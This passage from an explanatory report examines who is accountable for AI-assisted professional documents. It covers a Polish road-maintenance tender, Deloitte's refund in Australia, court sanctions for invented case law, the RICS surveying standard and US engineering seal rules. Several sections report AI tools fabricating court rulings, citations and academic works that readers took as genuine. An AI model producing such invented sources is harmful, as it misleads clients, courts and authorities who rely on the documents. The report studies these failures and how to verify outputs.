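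Exdrog replied that the number was only an example, reached by dividing the monthly minimum wage of 4,666 zloty by an estimated number of working hours. That calculation gives the same number if the month has 166 working hours. But the document contained no other hourly rate, and the Chamber concluded that Exdrog had priced the work using unlawfully low wages. The Chamber also upheld a complaint that Exdrog had attached no evidence to its 280-page explanation, such as supplier offers, contracts or payroll records.

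Nothing in the judgment connects the wage figure to AI. The outdated number could have come from a language model, which sometimes presents old facts as current, or from a person reusing last year's spreadsheet. Either way, a reviewer would have needed to check it against an outside source, because 28.10 looks as plausible as 30.50.

An authority *may* exclude a bidder for misleading information, but it *must* reject a bid whose low price the bidder cannot justify. Barczyk told the Polish press that the bid had failed because of its price and that the ruling did not mention AI. The claim about price was true but incomplete, and Barczyk made the claim about AI before the Chamber had released its written reasons.

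### Whether Exdrog went to court

Exdrog had 14 days from receiving the judgment to complain to the Warsaw Regional Court, and Barczyk said in October 2025 that it might. According to Żytko's July 2026 newspaper column, *Sztuczna inteligencja weszła na budowę. Jak można zyskać przewagę konkurencyjną używając AI?*, the written reasons came out in December. No public report of a complaint has appeared. Lynx Legal reports that the authority eventually chose Mika's bid, which suggests that the ruling stood.

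The same court has since shown little sympathy for the idea that a small piece of information should not decide a large tender. In September 2026 it upheld the exclusion of a consortium that had bid about 4.57 billion zloty for a railway project, in a dispute over its failure to disclose a 15,000-zloty environmental fine. That case, described in Infor.pl's *Kara 15 tys. zł wykluczyła najtańszego wykonawcę z kontraktu wartego miliardy* (2026), did not involve AI.

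The Exdrog ruling may not bind later bidders as firmly as its publicity suggests. *Uzasadnienie* (2026), the explanatory memorandum to a Polish procurement reform bill, criticises the Chamber's panels for reaching inconsistent decisions. Another panel could be stricter about professional misconduct, or more lenient toward a bidder that had checked most of its sources.

### The rivals who found the error

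Exdrog, the adviser or employee who drafted its document, and the authority that received it could each have caught the false rulings before the authority chose a winner and a competitor appealed. Either none of them checked the document, or none checked it well enough.

The authority's failure is harder to excuse because it had asked the right question, about VAT, and then accepted the answers. It told the Chamber that tax offices disagree about road maintenance, that bidders are responsible for their own taxes, and that it did not know enough to say who was right. The Chamber rejected this, noting that the authority had accepted bids based on contradictory tax rates when only one approach could be correct. Even if the authority could not judge the tax law, it could have checked whether a ruling existed without any expertise.

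It also overlooked problems in another bid for part 7. The contract required someone to be on call around the clock during the winter season, but a firm called Orfin had based its price explanation on six hours a day. Mika pointed this out too, and the Chamber ordered the authority to reject Orfin's bid.

The workload may help explain these lapses. One bidder, AVR, had to explain its prices for 22 of the 33 parts. With AI, a firm can produce hundreds of pages in a few days, but an official still has to read them. A test commissioned by Poland's public procurement office suggests that officials have to read closely. According to Wprost's *AI w zamówieniach publicznych?*, three AI models took the exam for membership of the Chamber, and their draft rulings cited nonexistent judgments but looked correct until the examiners studied them. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet,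 are now well out of date, so the test is weak evidence of how often current systems make such mistakes.

Competitors have a much stronger reason to look for errors in a bid. Mika paid 15,000 zloty to file an appeal that could win it a contract worth millions. The Chamber later ordered the authority, which had missed the error in Exdrog's bid, to reimburse seven-eighths of Mika's costs. Exdrog did not have to contribute.

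But even motivated rivals may not catch everything. A second group of competitors, led by ADIM, also appealed against Exdrog's bid in part 7. Like Mika, it objected to the hourly wage, but its appeal did not raise the invented tax rulings. ADIM may have noticed them and chosen not to mention them. If it didn't notice them, one of two expert readers missed the most serious falsehood in the document.

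Rivals can also check only what they are allowed to see. Mika had marked its price explanation as a trade secret, so ADIM could not examine it until the Chamber ordered the authority to disclose it. The Chamber also took 70 days to decide these appeals, although the legal limit is 15. According to *Uzasadnienie*, the Chamber met that limit in about 78 percent of cases in 2023 but only about 11 percent in 2025.

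Competitors never see most construction documents. A homeowner can compare the total on a roofing quote with other quotes, but the competing roofers don't get to check it. If the contractor's own review misses a mistake, the client may be the next person to notice it, halfway through the job.

In response to the case, Jan Styliński of the Polish construction employers' association called for a legal framework covering authorship and the duty to verify, and Barbara Dzieciuchowicz of the road builders' chamber wanted bidders to disclose whether and how they had used AI, according to Global Construction Review. Disclosure might have helped the authority decide what to check, but it would not have changed the outcome, because the Chamber ruled that Exdrog was responsible for false information regardless of its source. Dzieciuchowicz also warned that checking AI text can take as long as preparing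 the documents by hand, Notes from Poland reported.

### A draft that nobody reread

Another bidder in the same tender, a consortium, made a mistake that required no research to catch. It wanted to join two of the appeals on the authority's side to defend the contracts it had won, and the law gave it three days to file a notice stating its interest in the outcome. The statement in its notice began, in translation, "Here you go, here is a proposed statement of interest", followed by a competent paragraph of legal argument.

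That opening is typical of a chatbot's reply, although the Chamber did not say who or what had written it. The Chamber held that a *proposed* statement was only a draft and did not meet the legal requirement, even though the consortium's interest seemed obvious. Because nobody had reread the first line, the consortium lost its right to take part and could not argue its case. The Chamber then upheld both appeals and cancelled the awards. The consortium's arguments might not have saved the contracts, since the Chamber based its decision on the authority's failure to settle the VAT rates.

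### Deloitte's refund in Australia

Consulting firms have had the same problem with references. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report that it had agreed to pay Deloitte about A$440,000 to produce. It reviewed a computer system that helps penalize jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist and misquoted a court judgment. He told the Associated Press that he immediately recognized one book as invented because its subject was outside the field of the law professor named as its author.

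Deloitte issued a corrected version of the report that disclosed the use of a generative AI tool, and agreed to repay the final installment of its fee. The firm did not publicly blame the errors on AI. The department said the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

As in Poland, the client had accepted the document before an outsider found the errors. But Rudge was not competing for the contract and had no financial reason to check; he happened to know the literature. A government department can't count on such a reader for every report it buys, and a fabricated reference in a less familiar field might have gone unnoticed.

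Deloitte also faced milder consequences. Exdrog lost the whole contract for using false evidence to support a tax position that may have been right, while Deloitte kept most of its fee because its client still accepted the conclusions. The difference is partly legal, because public tender rules protect competitors from misleading bids, whereas a client who has already received a report can negotiate a price reduction.

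### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers have the longest record of this kind of error, and courts have written the clearest rules about it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies existing ethical duties to generative AI and says lawyers must check the accuracy of everything they submit to a court, including every citation. For other work, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a program on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not have to reread every contract in the full set. The opinion is advisory because each US state sets its own binding rules.

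A contractor could apply the same distinction. Checking a sample may be enough for cost codes the firm uses only to sort its own spending, but someone should open every source cited in a document meant to persuade a client or public authority.

England's High Court dealt with two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* in June 2025. In Ayinde's case, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing dispute, and the council's lawyers noticed when they could not find them. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research done by the client, who had used AI. Eighteen of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge handling the matter. The court held that lawyers must check such research against authoritative sources, whoever did it. It referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that serious cases could lead to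 contempt proceedings. It also said that guidance alone was not working, and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers needed to take practical steps.

Opposing lawyers, like Mika, have a strong incentive to check the other side's documents, but they do not always catch fabrications. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. It fined the lawyer $10,000 but refused to award the other side its legal fees for dealing with the problem, because that side had not reported the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them from the court.

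### Whether sanctions work

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It held just over 500 cases in early November 2025, when he was adding several a day. If he kept adding three a day, the total would exceed 1,500 by December 2026.

Sanctions have not stopped the problem. A New York judge imposed a widely reported $5,000 fine in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, and later courts have ordered larger payments. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from the case, reasoning that if fines and embarrassment deterred people, there would be fewer cases to cite.

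That reasoning is understandable but inconclusive, because nobody knows how many false citations there would have been without the fines. The number of decisions also depends on how many people use AI and how often somebody notices an error. Suppose that lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted documents one year, that 1 percent contain an invented case, and that courts detect half of them. The database gains 50 entries. The next year lawyers file 40,000 such documents, only 0.5 percent contain an invented case, and courts detect 80 percent of them. The database gains 160 entries, more than three times as many, although the error rate has halved.

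Many entries also involve people who represent themselves. They have no law license to lose and may never have heard of the fines, so their filings are weak evidence of whether sanctions deter professionals. To find out, a court would have to draw a random sample of lawyers' filings each year and look up every citation in them, including citations nobody had objected to.

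## The surveyors' rule that a named person must judge AI outputs

The Polish chamber told bidders to supervise AI with particular care but did not say how. Chartered surveyors have more detailed instructions. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), a professional standard from RICS, took effect worldwide on March 9, 2026. Its central rule is that a named surveyor must accept responsibility for using an AI output, based on a written decision that the output is reliable enough.

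Members don't have to use AI, as Ward points out in *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* (2026). Those who do must understand the basics of how these systems work and fail. RICS's *Key elements of the professional standard* separates the duties of individual members from those of firms that RICS regulates. A chartered surveyor who works for a building contractor that RICS doesn't regulate must still judge AI outputs, but the contractor doesn't have to keep the registers described below. An estimator who isn't a member has no duties under the standard.

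Suppose a quantity surveyor, who measures and prices building work, is preparing a cost plan for a 400-square-meter village hall. A cost plan divides a building's budget among its parts, such as the roof, walls and heating. The surveyor's firm, which RICS regulates, wants to use an AI program to draft the plan from the architect's drawings. The draft comes to £1.2 million, or £3,000 per square meter.

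### The material impact test

The standard covers AI outputs that have a "material impact" on a surveying service. The surveyor must consider whether an output can influence the service and, if so, what kind of influence it has in the circumstances. Pullinger and Rowlands give the examples of a document summary that the surveyor relies on in a report and text that forms a significant part of an opinion. A draft cost plan qualifies because it is most of what the client is paying for.

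Other uses are harder to classify. In its FAQs, RICS treats managing room bookings as incidental but warns that AI-drafted emails to clients may have a material impact. Suppose the surveyor measures and prices the hall by hand and uses AI only to assign each line to a part of the building. The client uses the subtotals to decide what to cut, so a £30,000 heating item listed under the roof could lead to a bad decision even though the total is right. The firm would be wise to treat this use as material too.

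A firm that decides its use of AI has a material impact must record that decision and its reasons. It doesn't have to record uses without a material impact, because RICS accepted complaints that this would create needless work for small firms. But the RICS Regulatory Tribunal makes the final decision on what is material. If it finds that an unrecorded use was material, the firm may have neither a reliability decision nor a note explaining why it thought it didn't need one. In doubtful cases, a firm could protect itself by writing a one-line note of its reasons.

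### What the firm must do before using the software

The firm must first assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool for the job, considering the alternatives, the risks to data, the risk and consequences of errors and bias, and any available information on environmental and social effects. It doesn't have to repeat the assessment for every building. A standing policy on cost plans is enough if it covers the required points and the firm reviews it periodically.

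The firm then keeps two registers. One lists each AI system that has a material impact, its purpose, the date of first use and the date of the next review. The other is a risk register, which must cover at least bias, wrong outputs, gaps in what the firm knows about the system, and what happens to the data the firm enters. Each entry gives the risk's likelihood and impact, the plan for managing it, how much risk the firm will accept, and a rating such as red, amber or green. For the hall software, one entry might note that the program tends to miss items shown only on cross-sections, and that a surveyor therefore checks every cross-section by hand. The staff responsible for the firm's AI decisions must review the risk register at least once a quarter.

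Before uploading drawings that contain private or confidential information, the firm must also get express written consent from the people affected and take reasonable steps to satisfy itself that the upload doesn't pose an unacceptable risk.

Before buying a system, the firm must send the supplier written questions about its training data, compliance with data law, environmental impact and liability, among other things. The minimum list leaves out how often the software gets quantities and prices wrong, which matters most for a cost plan. The firm must ask about the accuracy of the training data, but a system can learn from accurate data and still misread a drawing. The firm must also record how far anyone has tested the system in practice, though on a literal reading a truthful entry of "not tested" would be enough. A careful firm would also run the program on several old projects that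 it has already measured by hand.

If a supplier doesn't answer, the firm may still go ahead, but it must identify the risks of the missing information and record them in the risk register.

### What the client must know

Before using AI, the firm must tell the client in writing when and for what purpose it will do so. Its terms of engagement must explain which parts of the service involve AI, how the client can contest its use or seek redress, and the extent of any available insurance cover. They must also state how the client can opt out, "if at all", so the firm need not offer an opt-out.

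According to RICS's *Client information note*, the client can later ask for more information, including the type of system, its limitations, the firm's checks on the supplier and its decisions about reliability. The village hall committee could therefore ask why the surveyor trusted the £1.2 million figure, which gives the surveyor a reason to write a useful explanation.

Some respondents to the consultation on the draft standard suggested that a clear disclaimer should be enough. The working group rejected this because it wanted every client to benefit from human judgment, "not only the ones that say no to the disclaimer" (RICS, *Basis for Conclusions*, 2025).

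### The reliability decision

Once the software has drafted the cost plan, the surveyor must use professional judgment to decide whether it is reliable. Pullinger and Rowlands define this judgment as knowledge, skills, experience and professional skepticism, meaning a questioning attitude toward the evidence. The written decision has five required parts, which the surveyor could complete like this for the hall:

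| Required content | Entry for the village hall |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | The architect's latest drawings are complete. The ground is normal, although nobody has investigated the site yet. |
| Main concerns, including any about the underlying data | The draft prices heating and ventilation at £240 per square meter, which looks low. |
| Reason for each concern | The firm's last three halls averaged £330. The supplier's price data comes mostly from offices. |
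| Whether anything could lessen each concern | Yes. Repricing at £330 adds £36,000. |
| Effect on overall reliability, and a conclusion | The correction adds 3 percent. At £1,236,000, the plan can reasonably be used to decide whether to continue the design, but not to fix a contract price. |

An appropriately qualified surveyor must write this record or supervise whoever writes it. The record must name that surveyor, who accepts responsibility for using the output. RICS requires the name so that someone is accountable and can explain the decision later.

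The sign-off rule came from the consultation. One comment was that the existing sign-off procedures in RICS's valuation rules should be enough for AI-assisted work. The working group agreed that qualified surveyors already sign off reports written by others, but decided to add similar procedures to the AI standard because they would put more pressure on the person signing to be informed and involved.

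Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, in *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement*, argue that the reliability decision "is not new work", because surveyors already had a duty to judge what they rely on. This is less true of the requirement to record that judgement in writing. A surveyor who found a low heating price in a junior colleague's draft would normally have corrected it without writing down five kinds of information about it.

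If the surveyor decides that an output can't reasonably be used, they must tell the client in writing and give reasons. Read literally, the rule applies even if the surveyor throws the draft away and prepares the whole plan by hand.

The standard prescribes what the record must contain but not which checks the surveyor must make. It does not require the surveyor to remeasure a wall or compare a price with a finished building, though a court may well expect such checks. Solicitors Journal's *Eiger Funding v Ridge* describes a 2026 High Court case, unrelated to AI, in which a surveyor advising a lender on a housing development relied heavily on the developer's cost figures without testing them against objective benchmarks. The court found that a reasonably competent surveyor would have seen that the figures were unusually low. A surveyor who accepted the software's £240 for heating without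 looking at any finished halls would be open to the same criticism.

### How far the standard binds surveyors and courts

In RICS standards, "must" marks a mandatory requirement, while "should" marks recommended best practice, which a member may replace with something that works equally well or better. All the duties described above are "musts", so a firm can't review its risk register only once a year, even if its software rarely changes.

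RICS takes its standards into account when it decides in disciplinary proceedings whether a member acted appropriately and with reasonable competence. Pullinger and Rowlands think judges and adjudicators are likely to do the same. The law firm CMS agrees that the new duties will inform negligence claims (*RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors*, 2026).

A standard can be taken into account without being decisive. A missing register entry would not prove that the surveyor priced the hall's heating carelessly. If any competent surveyor would have questioned the price, keeping a perfect register would not excuse it. The reliability decision is likely to matter more in a dispute, because it shows what the surveyor knew at the time. If the surveyor listed the heating price there as a concern and then did nothing about it, the decision could be the client's best evidence.

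### Random samples in place of individual decisions

The rule has an exception for firms that automate outputs or produce them in high volume. Pullinger and Rowlands accept that checking each output and writing a decision about it is then generally "neither necessary nor proportionate". The firm must instead check random samples at regular intervals, though it remains responsible for every output.

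The limits of this exception are unclear because the standard doesn't define high volume or specify whether an output is a whole document or a single line. If the hall's cost plan has 150 lines, the firm could argue that this is high volume and check only 15 of them. But most cost plans have many lines, so on that reading the reliability decision would rarely apply to them. It makes more sense to treat the plan as one output that needs its own decision, and to reserve sampling for cases such as a firm that issues 500 similar quotes for small repairs every month.

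The standard also sets no sample size, although the size makes a large difference to what the firm finds. If 2 percent of the repair quotes are defective and the firm checks 20, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 67 percent. The chance that the sample includes at least one defective quote is therefore only about 33 percent.

For a 95 percent chance, the firm needs a sample of *n* quotes such that 0.98<sup>*n*</sup> is no more than 0.05:

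*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

The firm must therefore check 149 quotes, assuming the checker recognizes every defect. If the checker spots only half, the checker has a 1 percent chance of finding a defect in each quote (0.02 × 0.5). Replacing 0.98 with 0.99 in the formula gives 298.1, so the firm must check 299.

| Quotes checked | Chance of finding a defect if the checker spots all of them | Chance if the checker spots half |
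|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 18% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 149 | 95% | 78% |
| 299 | 99.8% | 95% |

These figures assume a very large supply of quotes. In a batch of 500 with ten defective ones, a checker who never missed a defect would need to review 129 quotes, still more than a quarter of the batch, to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one defective quote.

If a team checks 20 random quotes and finds nothing wrong, its manager can rule out only a very high error rate. Even if 14 percent of all the quotes were defective, a random sample of 20 would contain no defective quotes about 5 percent of the time.

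Monthly samples of 20 would add up to more than 149 in the eighth month, but by the end of that month the firm would have sent out about 80 defective quotes (8 × 500 × 0.02). The samples can be added together only while the software stays the same. If the supplier changes the underlying model in the fifth month, the first four months of checks apply to a product the firm no longer uses.

A random sample of 149 from a month's 500 quotes would contain about three of the ten defective ones and leave about seven with customers. To find the rest, the firm has to look for the cause of the defects and then search the remaining quotes for the same fault, although the standard does not spell out this step. Besides sampling at random, it could check every quote above a certain value, since one error in a large job can cost more than many errors in small ones.

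### Paperwork and real checking

RICS consulted on the draft in March and April 2025 and heard from 71 respondents. RICS reported that 61 percent thought the expectations were realistic and 64 percent said they could adopt the standard. The most common estimate of the time needed to comply was three to six months, but estimates ranged from 21 hours to two years. A group of 71 volunteers can't represent the whole profession, but their objections are worth considering.

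Many comments were about the burden on small firms. Some respondents feared that paperwork on low-risk systems would take time away from high-risk ones. Others suggested reviewing risks twice a year, or replacing the risk register with reasonable diligence and awareness. The working group replied that the standard applies only where AI has a material impact, which it considers high-risk by nature. It said that a more flexible approach would be too subjective to regulate, and that quarterly reviews by a risk committee are common and not onerous.

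That last answer suits a firm with a risk committee, but surveyors who work alone would be reviewing their own entries four times a year. RICS declined to write a separate standard for them and promised a summary instead. It did reject a proposal for compulsory outside audits, which spared firms a large expense.

Larger firms can build on the staff and systems they already have. Stockdale, Miah and McCaffrey (2026), who are all "AI champions" at the consultancy McBains, welcome the standard as guidance, "not as a burden". Their firm added the AI risks to its central risk register, which its AI champions help to review each quarter. It also chose a five-week online course that takes staff five to ten minutes a day, or roughly two to four hours in total. One of the three is the firm's head of digital and data, a post that a two-person practice is unlikely to have.

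Nella Pang, who runs a smaller firm and sat on the working group, told a RICS panel that AI lets firms like hers compete with global firms. If she is right, small firms have more to gain from AI than large ones, though they also have more trouble with the paperwork.

The lawyers Cusack and Everett (2025) call the additional burden "clear" in *A new era for surveyors*, but they consider compliance more than a formality because courts and disciplinary panels will look at it. Sawhney and colleagues, who work for RICS, expect breaches to cost far more than compliance, but they give no figure for either.

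The paperwork may not make anyone check more carefully. Paul Beeston, a partner at the consultancy Rider Levett Bucknall, told the same RICS panel that he worries about automation bias and thinks the emphasis on professional skepticism helps. In an interview for Williams's *What do surveyors really think of AI?* (2026), Adrian Tagg, a building surveyor and academic at the University of Reading, recalled cases in which writing "renew" instead of "replace" led to thousands of pounds in damages. A surveyor could complete all five parts of a reliability decision and still overlook a word like that.

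Software can also produce much of the paperwork. BankBuild, which sells a system for monitoring construction projects, advertises "Zero manual compliance" with the standard and describes firms that use it as compliant by default. Automating training records and review dates is sensible, but if a program also wrote the reliability decision, the client couldn't tell from it whether a surveyor had opened the drawings. The standard also doesn't require firms to measure how many errors their reviewers catch, for example by planting errors in drafts, so a firm could keep complete records without knowing whether its checking works.

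### Guidance and discipline since March 2026

RICS offers case studies for construction and other sectors, a sample risk document and answers to common questions. It does not appear to have revised the standard since March. Storey and colleagues recommend that RICS develop extensions for particular fields, including quantity surveying, in 2028 and 2029. An extension could set sample sizes and list minimum checks for a cost plan. CMS thinks norms for dip samples and reliability decisions may emerge from practice.

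In RICS's survey from the first quarter of 2026, 43 percent of construction respondents said their organizations did not follow the standard, including 26 percent who were unaware of it. Only 14 percent reported strong or full alignment. These figures don't measure breaches, because the survey included professionals who are not chartered surveyors and the standard came into force near the end of that quarter. Stockdale and colleagues note that firms have no formal way to confirm compliance, so a neglected register could go unnoticed until a client complains or RICS investigates.

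There is no known RICS disciplinary decision under the AI standard, and one would be surprising this soon. RICS's *Disciplinary Panel Hearing* (2026), from March, concerns an allegation that a candidate copied part of a qualification submission in March 2023. In April 2026, another RICS panel considered an allegation about work submitted in June 2023. At that pace, a breach in spring 2026 would reach a panel in 2029.

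In England, the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2026) has already struck off a registered foreign lawyer who had cited nonexistent cases, in its first ruling on a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings. The facts were extreme, as Mondaq's *AI Hallucinations Reach The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal* explains. The lawyer was already before the tribunal because of a criminal conviction and used AI to help prepare a defense. When the regulator pointed out the false citations, the lawyer sent a correction, also drafted with AI, that contained more false material. The tribunal said it would have imposed the same penalty for these failings alone.

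It reached that result by applying a lawyer's ordinary duties, without needing to find that AI had produced the errors. It considered typographical errors in citations too minor to count as misconduct. A RICS panel could similarly discipline a surveyor for an unchecked cost plan under the general rules of conduct. The AI standard makes some cases easier to prove, because a panel can check whether the surveyor made the written reliability decision.

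## The engineer's seal on a document drafted by AI

Under the RICS standard, a surveyor can decide whether a finished AI output is reliable enough to use. An engineer in the United States must also have controlled the preparation of any document they seal, so sealing an AI-drafted report can break the rules even if every figure in it is correct.

### What the seal certifies

A seal is a stamp or digital mark showing the engineer's name, license number and state. Each state writes its own licensing law, but the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), an association of the state boards, publishes templates that states can adopt or change. Its *Model Law* (2023) defines a seal as "a symbol, image, or list of information" and responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work.

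Its meaning comes from NCEES's *Model Rules*. Engineers must seal, sign and date all final engineering reports, drawings, specifications and calculations that they present to a client or public agency. The seal certifies that the engineer did the work or had responsible charge of it. An engineer can claim responsible charge only after meeting and documenting four conditions:

1. The client made the request directly to the engineer or the engineer's firm.
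2. The engineer supervised the preparation of the document and had input before its completion.
3. The engineer reviewed the final version.
4. The engineer had the authority to make any necessary changes, and made them.

An engineer's report on the cost of a bridge or retaining wall probably needs a seal, because it depends on engineering judgments about the ground and the structure. An ordinary contractor's quote doesn't need one because it is not an engineering document.

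Before the council's annual meeting in August 2026, one of its committees proposed a fuller definition of the seal: it would represent that the professional is "in responsible control of the sealed document." NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) records that the council's directors endorsed the idea. The motion only asked another committee to work on the wording. That wording needs a further vote, so the Model Law could not change before 2027.

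North Carolina's rule requires the knowledge and control that Samsami describes, and the power to change or reject the work while it is in progress. In an article on the rule's latest revision, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024) noted that the text no longer contains the word "employee", which makes the rule easier to apply to software drafts.

### NSPE's Case 24-02

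The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body, applies the society's code of ethics to short case studies. Its opinions are not legal advice, as NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* states, and a state board doesn't have to follow them. Case 24-02, one of a group of new cases that NSPE's *PE Matters* (2025) announced that September, deals with an engineer who used AI for two documents and checked only one of them properly.

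In NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a client hired Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. Engineer A had strong technical skills but was less confident in writing, and the mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had just retired.

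For the report, Engineer A put the client's information into an open-source AI program and refined the result with a few more prompts. Engineer A then compared key facts with journal articles, searched for copied phrases and adjusted the wording. The report went to the client marked as a draft, but with a seal.

Engineer A used an AI drafting tool to prepare the plans and specifications. The tool was new to the market, and Engineer A had never used it. Engineer A adjusted some elements to suit the site but this time gave the documents only a cursory review. Engineer A did not tell the client about the use of AI in either case.

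The client thought the report read as if two people had written it, but was otherwise satisfied. The plans had misaligned dimensions and left out safety features that local regulations required.

The Board considered three questions, including whether Engineer A had used AI ethically for the report. It found that the use was partly ethical. Engineer A knew the subject and had checked the text as thoroughly as an intern's draft would require, so the report remained under Engineer A's direction and control. But Engineer A had uploaded private information without the client's permission and had left out necessary technical citations.

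The Board treated the upload as "tantamount" to putting the client's information in the public domain. That is too broad as a general rule, because an open-source program can run on an engineer's own computer without sending data anywhere. It is unclear from the facts where this program ran.

On the second question, about the plans, the Board found nothing inherently unethical in using the drafting tool but concluded that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge over it. AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work. An engineer should set the guidelines and constraints for a solution, challenge what the program recommends, and accept the result only after understanding it.

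On the third question, the Board concluded that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless their contract required it. This conflicts with the opinion's discussion, where the Board reasoned that AI "fundamentally shaped" both documents, which warranted disclosure under the code's duty to give credit for engineering work. In its conclusion, the Board advised engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role. RICS, by contrast, requires chartered surveyors to notify the client in writing in advance.

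Engineer A used AI to write the first draft of both documents for the same client, so the depth of review explains most of the difference between the first two answers. The Board inferred the poor review of the plans partly from the errors the client found. If the tool had happened to get the dimensions right, the client might never have complained, but Engineer A would have checked just as little.

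Engineer A should still have failed in that case, because NSPE's *Responsible Charge* requires the engineer to take an active part "from conception to completion", and reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them is not enough. The report comes closer to passing that test than it might seem to, because Engineer A had observed the site for over a year, gathered the material and steered the prompts before there was any draft to review.

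### Guidance from licensing boards

Licensing boards, unlike NSPE, can take away an engineer's license. Representatives of the state boards adopted a joint position on AI at their 2025 annual meeting (NCEES, 2025). It tells engineers to independently check AI outputs before using them and to document the methods, data sources and assumptions. Engineers must not use AI to work outside their own competence. The position also urges each state board to write its own guidelines.

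The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the text to its licensees in January 2026. In its covering letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), the board described a noticeable national increase in AI-generated plans and technical analyses and stated that the position was not part of Idaho law.

Canadian regulators take a similar position. The *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) from PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, supports "responsible, transparent, and confident use" of AI. Alberta's regulator, APEGA, tells engineers to treat AI results like those from software, calculators or lookup tables, and to confirm that they are accurate and appropriate. Its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) says that anyone who can't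 judge whether an AI result is valid shouldn't use AI tools in their practice.

The comparison with calculators is right about the engineer's responsibility, but it could mislead an engineer about how much checking is needed. A calculator that multiplies correctly today will do so tomorrow, but an AI tool may read one drawing correctly and misread the next.

North Carolina's board goes further in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), under which an engineer must oversee all the data that goes into the tool and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. The engineer must also keep records of the inputs, the processing methods, any assessment of the tool and the steps taken to validate the results. These records are meant to support the engineer's claim of responsible charge if anyone disputes it.

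Boards are also working out how to investigate complaints. Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, argues in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that investigators should ask whether AI was the right tool and whether the engineer used it properly, under professional oversight, and accepted full responsibility for the output, not just whether the engineer used AI. Cornett recommends starting with administrative tasks such as scheduling and summaries before using AI on anything that needs a seal. These are personal views, not NCEES policy.

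### Three engineers and a retaining wall

Suppose a town wants to replace a 300-foot retaining wall and asks an engineer for a sealed cost report. An AI tool drafts the report, with 120 line items and a total of $340,000.

The first engineer sees the report only when it is finished, reads it in ten minutes, or five seconds per line, and seals it. A much slower reading would still not meet the second NCEES condition, because the engineer had no input while the tool was preparing the report. Nor would it meet the Alabama Administrative Code, which requires the engineer to have made the decisions on technical matters of policy and design, because the software made them here.

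The engineer might still be able to use the report. The NCEES rules let an engineer take over certain work from another licensed engineer if they redo all the professional services, including calculations and building code research, but they don't have to repeat the drafting. Although this provision isn't about AI, it suggests that an engineer with an AI-drafted report could keep the tool's layout and wording but would have to redo the engineering behind the numbers.

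The second engineer decides the wall's dimensions, the soil conditions and the date of the prices before running the tool. When the draft arrives, the engineer recalculates the main quantities. The wall is 10 feet high and 1 foot thick, on a footing 6 feet wide and 1.5 feet deep:

(300 × 10 × 1) + (300 × 6 × 1.5) = 5,700 cubic feet, or about 211 cubic yards

At $900 per cubic yard, the concrete costs $190,000, or 56 percent of the total. This engineer has a good claim to responsible charge, provided they also review the other 44 percent, because North Carolina expects knowledge and control of *all* aspects of the work.

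Recalculating the concrete won't reveal a missing item, such as temporary supports to hold back the soil during construction. Engineer A's plans also left out safety features. The second engineer could guard against such omissions by listing the expected items before opening the draft.

The third engineer uses a tool that predicts the total from data on thousands of earlier projects. The engineer can't reproduce its method, but checks the result against three similar walls the firm has built. Those walls cost $1,050, $1,120 and $1,210 per foot, and the prediction is $1,133 per foot, so it looks reasonable.

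Whether that is enough depends on the regulator. APEGA requires due diligence, and a comparison with past projects could satisfy that for an early forecast if the engineer understands the tool's limits. In North Carolina, it depends on what "reproducing the output" means. A more sensible reading is that the engineer must be able to reach the result by ordinary engineering methods, since requiring the engineer to repeat the model's internal calculations would exclude almost every modern AI tool. The guidelines also call for results that the engineer can fully understand, so an engineer there who can't explain the $340,000 shouldn't seal it.

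The comparison is also a weak check. If the prediction left out $20,000 of drainage, the correct total would be $360,000, or $1,200 per foot, which fits the past projects as well as $1,133 does. The third engineer would do better to prepare a conventional estimate, seal that, and treat the AI figure as a second opinion. For an early forecast, the NCEES rules also allow a preliminary document to go out without a seal if it says so in large bold letters, although the engineer could still face a negligence claim over it.

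### The moral crumple zone

All these rules place responsibility on the person who signs. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains how this can be unfair. When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person protects the system's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

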